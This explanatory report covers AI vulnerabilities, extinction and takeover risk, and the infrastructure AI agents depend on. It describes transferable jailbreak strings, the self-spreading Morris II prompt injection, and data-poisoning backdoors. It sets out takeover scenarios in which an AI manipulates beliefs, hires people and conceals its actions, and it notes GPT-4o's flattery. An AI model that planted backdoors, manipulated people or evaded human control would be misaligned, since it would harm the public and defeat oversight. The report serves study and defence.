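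Governments have only partly restricted the creation of mirror organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding it if it could have significant negative consequences for society. The policy notes that stopping all dangerous research of this type, whoever pays for it, would take further legislation. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends international action, such as a global forum to agree on red lines. A ban under the Biological Weapons Convention is still a proposal.

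*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules must be in place before the first mirror organism exists. Governments usually tighten safety rules after an accident, but containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The paper recommends that the United States work with China in particular, and commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so.

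Pathogens do not infect computer chips. A pandemic could still harm digital agents by making technicians ill, but the digital equivalent of an infectious disease has to come through software or data.

### One set of weights, one set of flaws

A model's instances are more like a field of cloned Lumper potatoes than a human population, because they all run from the same weights. An input that makes one instance misbehave will usually work on the others. An attacker doesn't have to target each instance separately, because an AI agent that reads email or web pages may come across instructions hidden there and follow them as if they came from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

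Attacks can also transfer between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small, freely available models to find strings of characters that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings worked on some commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen. By trying several strings, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with over 80% of requests, though Claude 2 complied with only about 2%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, in which members of the public were invited to attack 22 AI agents. Only about 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, but those often worked on other models and other tasks.

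Malicious text can also spread like an infection. In 2024 Stav Cohen and colleagues built a test system of AI email assistants and sent one a message that made it copy the message into its replies. Assistants that received those replies could then pass it on. The researchers named it Morris II, after a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

A flaw can also enter during training, before a model is copied. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, and an attacker can publish text there to plant a flaw. This attack, called data poisoning, can create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison.

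Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the percentage of poisoned text in the training data hardly mattered. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked for every size of model. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poisoned text was only 0.00016% of their training data, about 600 times less than the 0.1% that earlier work assumed.

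The figure of 250 may not carry over to leading commercial models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also a fairly harmless fault, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a more worrying backdoor. They further trained an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model otherwise behaved normally, so ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor.

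A backdoor of this kind has no close human equivalent. Disease can kill or incapacitate people, but it does not make them work for whoever released it. Someone who knows the trigger could turn every copy of an aligned AI against the people it is supposed to protect, without damaging any servers.

### Do different models fail differently?

Using several models should reduce the chance of a shared failure, as planting several kinds of potato would have done. There is some evidence for this in *Subliminal Learning*. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists picked up the preference, even though the numbers had no visible connection to owls, but generally only if it had started from the same underlying model as the first.

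Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would match a third of the time if they picked among those options at random. They chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

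Some of this agreement may have causes other than shared flaws. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and the answer key for the test that Kim and colleagues used has known mistakes. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same error, which happens more often with accurate models. Two models that share a mistake about history or chemistry also don't necessarily share a security hole.

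Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market that works much like the formula for common-cause failure. Each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. In the formula, these numbers imply a shared cause with a probability of about 0.2. Some of that is reasonable agreement about who is unqualified, so 0.2 overestimates shared error, but the 20 models' judgments were still far from independent.

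An AI with many copies could deliberately make them less alike by training them differently or running them on different software, but this would make coordination harder. Copies with the same weights begin with the same goals and can predict one another well, while copies with different training might disagree about what to do. Human populations vary through ordinary reproduction and have to coordinate despite their differences.

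### The CrowdStrike update

The best-known recent failure of this type happened in ordinary software, without an attack. CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs deep inside the Windows operating system to catch intruders early. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a routine file to help Falcon recognise new attacks. The file required 21 pieces of data, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read a part of memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

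CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the next few days, and the insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies had lost $5.4 billion.

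Having three separate data centres did not protect a hospital if all three ran Falcon on Windows. Computers that ran other operating systems or were switched off for those 78 minutes were unaffected. CrowdStrike has since released such files in stages, so that a fault shows up on a few machines before it can reach the rest. This lowers c in the formula without adding sites.

### Patches and vaccines

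CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, much faster than any response to a new disease. Scientists published the genome of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the United Kingdom became the first country to authorise a fully tested vaccine that December, almost 11 months later. Health workers then had to vaccinate people one at a time. A software company can send a corrected file to millions of machines at once, or restore the previous version.

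Restoring the computers took longer than fixing the file. Many of the crashed computers could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike took ten days to get about 99% of the affected systems back online. Owners can also be slow to install a fix. Microsoft released a patch for a security flaw in Windows in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry malware used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

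AI companies that run models on their own servers avoid this delay because they can replace the model for every user at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the update made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. It could not have done this if users had been running downloaded copies of the model on their own computers.

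Restoring an older version also helps only if that version lacks the flaw. A programmer can often find and rewrite the faulty line in an ordinary program, but nobody can yet reliably find and remove a backdoor among a model's billions of weights. More training may weaken the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned models on clean text, one backdoor slowly became less effective, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

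Attackers can also practise on a copy of an AI model, which they can't do with a human immune system. Anyone with the weights can test millions of inputs in private and restart the model after every failure, and the developer will see nothing until one of them works on the real system. Developers can run the same search before they release a model, but they have to choose their defences before attackers choose their attacks. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues designed attacks specifically for 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, though most of the original tests had reported almost no successful attacks. Stored weights stay just as vulnerable after an attack until someone changes them, whereas an immune system that survives an infection usually responds better to the next one.

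## How hard it would be to kill everyone

Some people who warn that AI could doom humanity mean literal extinction, while others also include the collapse of civilisation or humans losing control of society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Surveys often combine these outcomes. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or something equally bad. The answers don't show how many of them expected extinction itself.

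Killing people, breaking a society and ending the species require very different amounts of force. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived. The Aztec and Inca empires fell to small Spanish forces and their local allies, but tens of millions of indigenous people live in the Americas today.

According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to overcome both people's spread across many environments and their ability to understand a threat and respond in time to end the human species.

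### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, in May 2025. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Their reasoning, which Vermeer gave in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all.

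One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so the team tried to construct one. They asked how an AI might use nuclear war, disease and climate change, and whether anyone would survive each one. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to kill people, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

Vermeer and colleagues found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold. That is one warhead for every 11,000 square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, an area about the size of Jamaica. Vermeer writes that there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and that the explosions would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

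Most deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Smoke from burning cities could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests, an effect called nuclear winter. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one group's estimate that over five billion people could die after a war between Russia and the United States, which would leave roughly three billion alive. Another group expects less smoke and a milder effect.

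A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* is less confident that anyone would survive. In October 2026 it ranked 17 threats to health. 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the commission put only nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI in its top category, for threats that could cause extinction before 2100. It considered both unlikely, as Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) also reports. The commission left asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes out of the top category because it thought they were extremely unlikely in that period. The ranking therefore reflects likelihood as well as deadliness, but it still conflicts with RAND's conclusion on nuclear war.

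RAND's team took disease more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 3,000 people out of 8.2 billion, a pathogen would have to kill about 99.99996%. But the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality.

In that case, the main obstacle to extinction would be the people the disease never reached, because some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. If one person in a thousand escaped infection, about eight million people would remain, even if the disease killed everyone it infected. The team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but didn't rule it out.

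The team also concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of them would leave people nowhere to live. That is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

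The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as calling the release of certain gases a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of the study's hypothesis. The report adds that AI's contribution is unclear, since people could release the gases without it. Anyone who tried would have to run a very large chemical industry and hide its purpose from international monitors. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than the one it started from: extinction is possible, but it would be very hard to carry out.

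The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these four, but finds it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

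Vermeer nevertheless opposed shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people want its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. The article recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would make people safer whether the danger came from an AI or from other people.

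### Survivors in isolated places

RAND's case for resilience depends on some people being out of reach, and some historical evidence supports it. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 1–5% of the world's population, and knows of no credible work showing how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. Disease has contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions since 1500. Some researchers think groups of people would survive the impact of an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, though the philosopher Toby Ord considers the risk of extinction from such an impact high.

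One study that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites used the long survival of humans and their closest extinct relatives to estimate the risk of human extinction from natural causes at below one in 870,000 per year. The researcher Seth Baum cautions that this estimate leaves out how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Early humans did not depend on a power grid, but if power and food supplies failed today, cities would quickly become uninhabitable, and most people now live in or near one.

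The location of survivors matters as well as their number. Suppose a disease killed 9,999 out of every 10,000 people everywhere. A city of ten million would have about 1,000 survivors, a town of 10,000 would have about one, and most villages would have none. The 800,000 people left in the world would have to find each other, and nearly all of them would have lost their families. If the survivors instead lived in communities that the disease never reached, they would still have their families, skills and leaders.

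Some of the most isolated communities are too small to restart the species on their own. Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic more than 2,000 kilometres from the nearest inhabited land, has about 240 people. New Zealand has more than five million, but it imports fuel and medicines, so its people could survive a pandemic abroad but lose much of their modern economy.

Unlike a natural disaster, a hostile AI could search for survivors. The RAND team thought an AI would need to take further action against isolated groups after a pandemic. Humanity's long record of surviving volcanoes and plagues is therefore weak evidence that it would survive an opponent that keeps attacking. But the AI would have to keep its own machines running while the people who used to maintain them were dying.

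The RAND report also considers combinations of threats. If an attacker used several methods, no single one would have to kill nearly everyone, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that disasters can make each other worse, but still thinks total extinction would be very hard to cause, even with several disasters together.

### Control without killing everyone

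The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Its main objection is that those who take power by force seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of their opponents' ability to resist, that the rest give up.

The Observatory gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By its figures, the bombing killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The same proportion of today's world population would be about a million people, which is far short of extinction.

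An AI might need even less violence than this. The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people's beliefs through the media so effectively that they wouldn't resist. It could also steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed.

Once humans had lost control, the AI could bring about extinction, if it wanted to, by any means and over any length of time. A commenter defending the reply adds that a ruler with full control could order some people to kill others, as has happened in many genocides. On this view, RAND's team calculated how hard it would be to kill everyone while people could still fight back or hide, but an AI could deal with their resistance first.

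The Observatory also objects to the choice of three threats, because an AI much smarter than the RAND team would have no reason to limit itself to methods the team had thought of. It finds the full report more worrying than Vermeer's article. The report treats two of the three ways AI might lead to nuclear war as serious risks, and stops short of calling them extinction risks only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. On disease, the team thought an AI would need either human help or widely available, capable robots. The Observatory replies that an AI could hire or persuade people to help.

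The Observatory does approve of RAND's focus on what AI could do rather than on whether it will be aligned, because a sufficiently capable AI could be dangerous whether it pursued its own goals or malicious people used it. But it asks RAND to redo the analysis and publish new conclusions.

Some readers were unconvinced, and one wrote that the Observatory should have described a concrete way for an AI to kill everyone. That reader also accused it of changing the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. This is a fair defence of the study, but a weaker defence of Vermeer's advice against halting AI development. Permanent control by an AI would also be a reason for caution, even if everyone survived, and RAND did not study that outcome.

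When the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam, German troops had already been fighting there for four days, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had been killed or would soon die, and Germany was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. Bombing alone often fails to force a surrender. German air raids in 1940 and 1941 killed more than 40,000 civilians in Britain, about one in every 1,100 people, but Britain fought on. It still had a navy and an air force, and there was no German army on its main island.

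So no fixed percentage of deaths makes a population give up. This doesn't refute the Observatory's broader point, which is about the ability to resist. But Germany also had soldiers to occupy the country it had defeated. An AI would need robots or human supporters to occupy a country, and it would face many governments, nine of which have nuclear weapons.

The occupation after the Dutch surrender is better evidence for the Observatory than the surrender itself. The German occupiers and their collaborators used Dutch population registers, police and railways to deport about 107,000 of the roughly 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands. Only about 5,000 of those deported survived, so nearly 90 times as many people died as in the bombing. Control of the country made killing on this scale much easier and left the victims few places to hide.

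The occupation ended after five years because armies from outside defeated Germany. An AI would have unlimited time only if its control covered the whole world and nobody could overthrow it. The Observatory assumes that such control would probably last. That may be right for an AI that doesn't age or die, but the Dutch example can't show it.

Control would also make RAND's fourth requirement easier to meet. In the team's pandemic scenario, the people who maintain the AI's machines die along with everyone else, so the AI would have to manage without them almost immediately. An AI that ruled living people could make them keep its power stations running while they built their replacements.

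### Extinction as a side effect

RAND's first requirement, that the AI must aim to cause extinction, is also open to dispute. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that an AI truly indifferent to humanity would destroy it anyway. The RAND team may be right that nobody would cause extinction by accident in the three scenarios they studied, but none of those includes an AI that has already taken over and is expanding its industry without regard for people.

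In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guesses that if unaligned AIs seized effectively all power, there would be about a 25% chance that every human would die within 300 years as a result. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt guesses that about 35% of people would die on average. These guesses imply an expected death toll of about half the world's population (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51).

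Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk in this estimate, about 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion, which might boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere for energy and materials. Only about 4 points come from AIs that actively want people dead or want to do something just as bad to them. The rest comes from the takeover itself, since killing many people might make it easier to seize or keep power.

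The estimate is no higher because Greenblatt thinks such an AI would give up very little by keeping people alive. Doing so would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a slight wish to keep people alive might therefore save them, though perhaps only in shelters on a ruined planet. The AI might have that wish because it cares a little about people, or because it expects to meet others who would reward it for sparing them.

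Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight reason of this kind, and a 20% chance that a slight reason would not be enough, for example because several AIs might be competing so fiercely that none could slow down without falling behind. That leaves about a 70% chance that a slight reason exists and is enough (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). Greenblatt then adjusts this result for other possibilities, such as AIs that care much more about people or have no interest in rapid expansion.

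A commenter who accepts this reasoning puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt says everyone would die if AIs had all the power and no reason to keep people alive, so the commenter's figure would make extinction the most likely result of a takeover. Neither set of numbers is based on measurements, and Greenblatt describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative subject. The disagreement is almost entirely about what the AI would want. The number of people and how widely they are spread matter far less after a takeover than before one, because people would then survive only if the AI allowed it.

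RAND's evidence is about whether the species would survive while people are still free to hide, adapt and defend themselves. It gives good reason to doubt that a single war or epidemic would kill everyone, but it is little help in judging whether an AI could break a society or take control of one. The Observatory's evidence is about control, which an AI may be able to take while killing few people or none. Concluding that extinction would follow requires a further claim about what the AI would do with its power. RAND's findings are also less reassuring about individual survival than about the survival of the species, because a nuclear war could kill five billion people, about 60% of those alive today, without causing extinction.

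## Electricity, chips and buildings: what digital agents depend on

RAND's fourth requirement for extinction was that an AI could keep operating without people to maintain it. Even with people's help, an instance needs constant electricity and cooling, and the equipment that provides them comes from a few factories. But losing a factory would affect a running instance much less than losing a power line, because the instance already has its chips and could run for years after the last chip factory closed.

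### From ore to chips

Chips start as refined silicon, and the equipment around them needs copper, gallium and other metals. China controls 80–90% of the world's refining of silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (Van de Graaf, 2025). The Chinese government restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and has since added tungsten, indium and several others. By 2030, data centres could account for more than a tenth of the world's demand for gallium, but only about 2% of its demand for copper and silicon. AI companies could probably get through a copper shortage by outbidding other buyers, but a gallium shortage would be harder to get through because China could withhold most of the supply.

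The 2026 war with Iran disrupted the supply of one of these inputs, helium. Chip factories use it to cool wafers, the thin silicon discs on which they make chips, because it carries heat well and does not react with other materials. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply in 2025. The war began on 28 February 2026. Accounts differ on whether Iran attacked Ras Laffan, the industrial city where Qatar processes its gas, that day or on 2 March. Qatar's state energy company halted production there. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* described Ras Laffan as one of only two places able to produce helium pure enough for chips.

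This took 5.2 million cubic metres of helium a month off the market, and prices had doubled by mid-March, according to Aris's *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (2026). An industry expert quoted in The National's *Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports* (2026) thought other suppliers could replace only around half of this. But in late April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) reported no immediate threat to chip production. The biggest chipmaker, TSMC, ran its most advanced established production lines at full capacity from April to June, according to Focus Taiwan. So losing nearly a third of the supply of an essential gas did not stop chip production within four months, though a longer shortage might have.

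Replacing the machines that print the chips would be much harder. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. Each machine produces this light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of tin a second. ASML ships a few dozen machines a year, and each costs well over $100 million. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype that produced this light but had not yet made a working chip.

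Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading AI models, and Van de Graaf writes that TSMC makes them almost exclusively in Taiwan. Taiwan's share is smaller by broader measures. TSMC had 69.9% of world sales of chips made to other companies' designs in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), but that market includes simpler chips for cars and appliances. Evertiq put Taiwan's share of world factory capacity in 2023 at 68% for advanced chips and nearly 80% for the generations that use extreme ultraviolet light. The 68% share was expected to fall to 60% by 2027.

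TSMC's competitors are catching up. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both brought newest-generation chips to market before TSMC did. TSMC has also started making AI chips in Arizona. But a war over Taiwan could still remove most of the world's supply of new AI chips, and building replacement factories would take years.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, according to its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

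A break in the supply of new chips would hurt an AI that needed to expand long before it hurt one that only needed to survive. Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, which was possible only because companies kept installing new chips. Without new chips, growth would stop almost at once, but the chips already in place would keep working until they wore out.

### Power stations and transformers

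The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which was 1.5% of the world's electricity and 17% more than they used the year before. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. The agency expects them to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. A large AI data centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, as much as 100,000 households, and the largest one under construction could use as much as two million households.

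Data centres use such a small share of electricity that a country could lose most of its power stations and still generate enough for them, if the grid operator gave them priority. Delivering the power would be harder. Grids send electricity over long distances at hundreds of thousands of volts, because a higher voltage needs less current and so wastes less energy as heat. Transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it near the customer. The large ones can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build them to order.

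In the United States, buyers waited about 50 weeks for a large transformer in 2021 and 120 weeks on average in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* puts the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for those at power stations. By May 2026, waits for high-capacity units were as long as four years, according to analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

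Researchers at Johns Hopkins University expect this to get worse, with supply possibly falling well behind US demand as early as 2027 and acute shortages by 2030 (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Data centres could account for up to two-thirds of the gap, and a trade disruption would raise the shortfall to 25% (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Patrick Tarver, a middleman who sells transformers, told Power Magazine that there was no shortage. Tarver said 12 to 14 months was enough once the buyer had approved the drawings, and blamed utilities for asking only their usual suppliers. Tarver has an interest in saying so, but the disagreement suggests that purchasing rules cause part of the wait.

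Much of the remaining wait for a new transformer is spent in a queue behind other buyers, and after a disaster a government could move damaged substations to the front. Utilities can also repair transformers and send power by other routes. In April 2013, gunmen shot 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. The utility rerouted power, avoided a major blackout and had the substation working again within a month. These measures would not help much if hundreds of transformers failed at once, because the spares would run out and the factories that make more might have no power.

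### Cooling, cables and backup power

The IEA expects the most powerful server racks, each about the size of a large refrigerator, to draw as much electricity at their peak as 65 households by 2027. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, so a failed cooling pump can stop an instance almost as quickly as a power cut. Some data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and Van de Graaf writes that cooling can take millions of gallons a day. Two-thirds of the data centres built in the US since 2022 are in regions that were already short of water.

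The need for fibre-optic cables is less urgent, because an instance keeps running if its data centre loses contact with the outside world. However, it can no longer reach users, other machines or copies of itself elsewhere. In January 2022 a volcanic eruption cut the only undersea cable connecting Tonga to the rest of the world, and repairs took about five weeks. Large data centres usually have several cables on different routes, so a single cut is more likely to slow their traffic than to isolate them. When several cables failed in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted traffic, with longer delays.

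When the grid fails, batteries usually take over at once and last for several minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site, and many operators keep enough for one to three days. After that, they depend on deliveries. When Hurricane Sandy flooded Lower Manhattan in October 2012, water disabled the pumps that supplied one data centre's 17th-floor generator, so staff and customers carried diesel up the stairs in buckets.

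Some AI data centres have less protection against power cuts. In November 2025 Microsoft said it had left out backup generators and batteries for the AI chips at its new Atlanta site, because the local grid was reliable and doing without them saved money. An agent running only on those chips would stop as soon as the grid failed.

### The attack on Amazon's data centres

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing company, divides each of its regions into availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centres, has its own power and network connections, and is some distance from the others, so a fire or local power cut should disable only one zone.

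On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline, and cites the Uptime Institute as calling the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of this size. AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power supplies. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes how the outages spread to banks and payment services.

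The zones had separate power supplies, but all were within range of the same drones, so the war could cause them all to fail.

Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore one of the zones in the Emirates, and its whole Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Customers who had kept data only there lost it. Others had to move their work to different regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026).

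An AI model with copies of its weights in Europe or America would have lost only the instances running in the damaged buildings. Dispersal within a region had failed, but spreading copies over thousands of kilometres worked. The attack also showed that an enemy can permanently disable a data centre for relatively little money. Iran mass-produces drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while a large AI data centre costs billions. Data centres are also easy to find, since the IEA can follow their construction by satellite. People under attack can go to a shelter or leave the city, whereas moving a data centre takes months. The Emirates may put future data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

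### Electromagnetic pulses and solar storms

Bombs and drones have to reach each building, but a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can affect electronics across a continent. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. When the Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons, they give off a powerful burst of radio waves called an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse doesn't directly hurt people on the ground.

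*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a later paper by the leader of RAND's extinction study, describes three parts of the pulse. The first is very fast and does the most damage to electronics. The second resembles lightning. The third is slower and disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, which can drive currents through long power lines.

The fast part can reach about 50,000 volts per metre. At that strength it would induce about 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more energy. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the field about tenfold (20 decibels), so the same wire inside would pick up about 50 volts. Concrete and brick give less but still significant protection, and many devices have some built-in defence against static electricity.

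The strongest fields also cover a limited area. The field generally reaches peak strength on the ground only if the explosion is less than 100 kilometres up. Such an explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Iceland. Covering the 48 contiguous US states at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions.

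Vermeer concludes that the effect of an electromagnetic pulse on computers inside buildings is highly uncertain and probably impossible to know without setting off a real one. Power grids are more exposed because their lines run outdoors for hundreds of kilometres. In July 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test named Starfish Prime. Joshua Keating's *How to kill a rogue AI* recounts that the pulse knocked out street lights and telephones in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. But most electronics in 1962 had no microchips, so the test is a poor guide to what would happen to a modern data centre.

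Solar storms threaten grids in a similar way to the slow part of a nuclear pulse. The sun sometimes throws out a huge cloud of charged gas, which usually takes one to three days to reach the Earth. The cloud disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long power lines and into transformers, which can overheat. A solar storm has no equivalent of the pulse's fast part, so it would leave chips on the ground mostly unharmed, though possibly without power.

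On 13 March 1989, a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity, most of them for about nine hours. The strongest storm on record, the Carrington Event of 1859, gave telegraph operators electric shocks. In 2013 the insurance market Lloyd's of London estimated that a storm of that size today could leave 20 to 40 million Americans without power for 16 days to two years. The organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid had reached a milder conclusion in 2012, that the grid would most likely shut down because of unstable voltage, with only limited damage to equipment.

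The disagreement is mainly about how many transformers would burn out. If most only switched off, engineers could restore power within hours or days, as they did in Quebec. If hundreds burned out, the areas they served might wait years for replacements. Operators can use the day or more of warning before a solar storm to protect the grid, for example by reducing the load on vulnerable transformers, but a nuclear pulse could come without warning.

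### When people and computers share a grid

A long blackout would therefore harm both people and digital agents. Of the 21 large AI data centres that companies are now building in the United States, all but two lie no more than 65 kilometres from a city with 100,000 or more residents, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). Cutting off a whole region's electricity to stop the computers would also cut power to the pumps and hospitals those cities need.

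Without outside help, a typical data centre and a modern city would fail at different speeds. The times below are approximate.

| Time without the grid | Data centre | People in the city |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Batteries run the servers until generators start; servers without backup stop | Nearly everyone is safe, but some people on home ventilators are in danger |
| One to three days | Generators run out of fuel and all instances stop | Water tanks empty and taps run dry; hospitals run short of generator fuel |
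| Several weeks | Servers are off, with weights intact on their disks | People die from dirty water, lack of medical care, heat or cold; food runs short |
| Many months | Weights may still be readable | Hunger and disease could kill a large part of the population |

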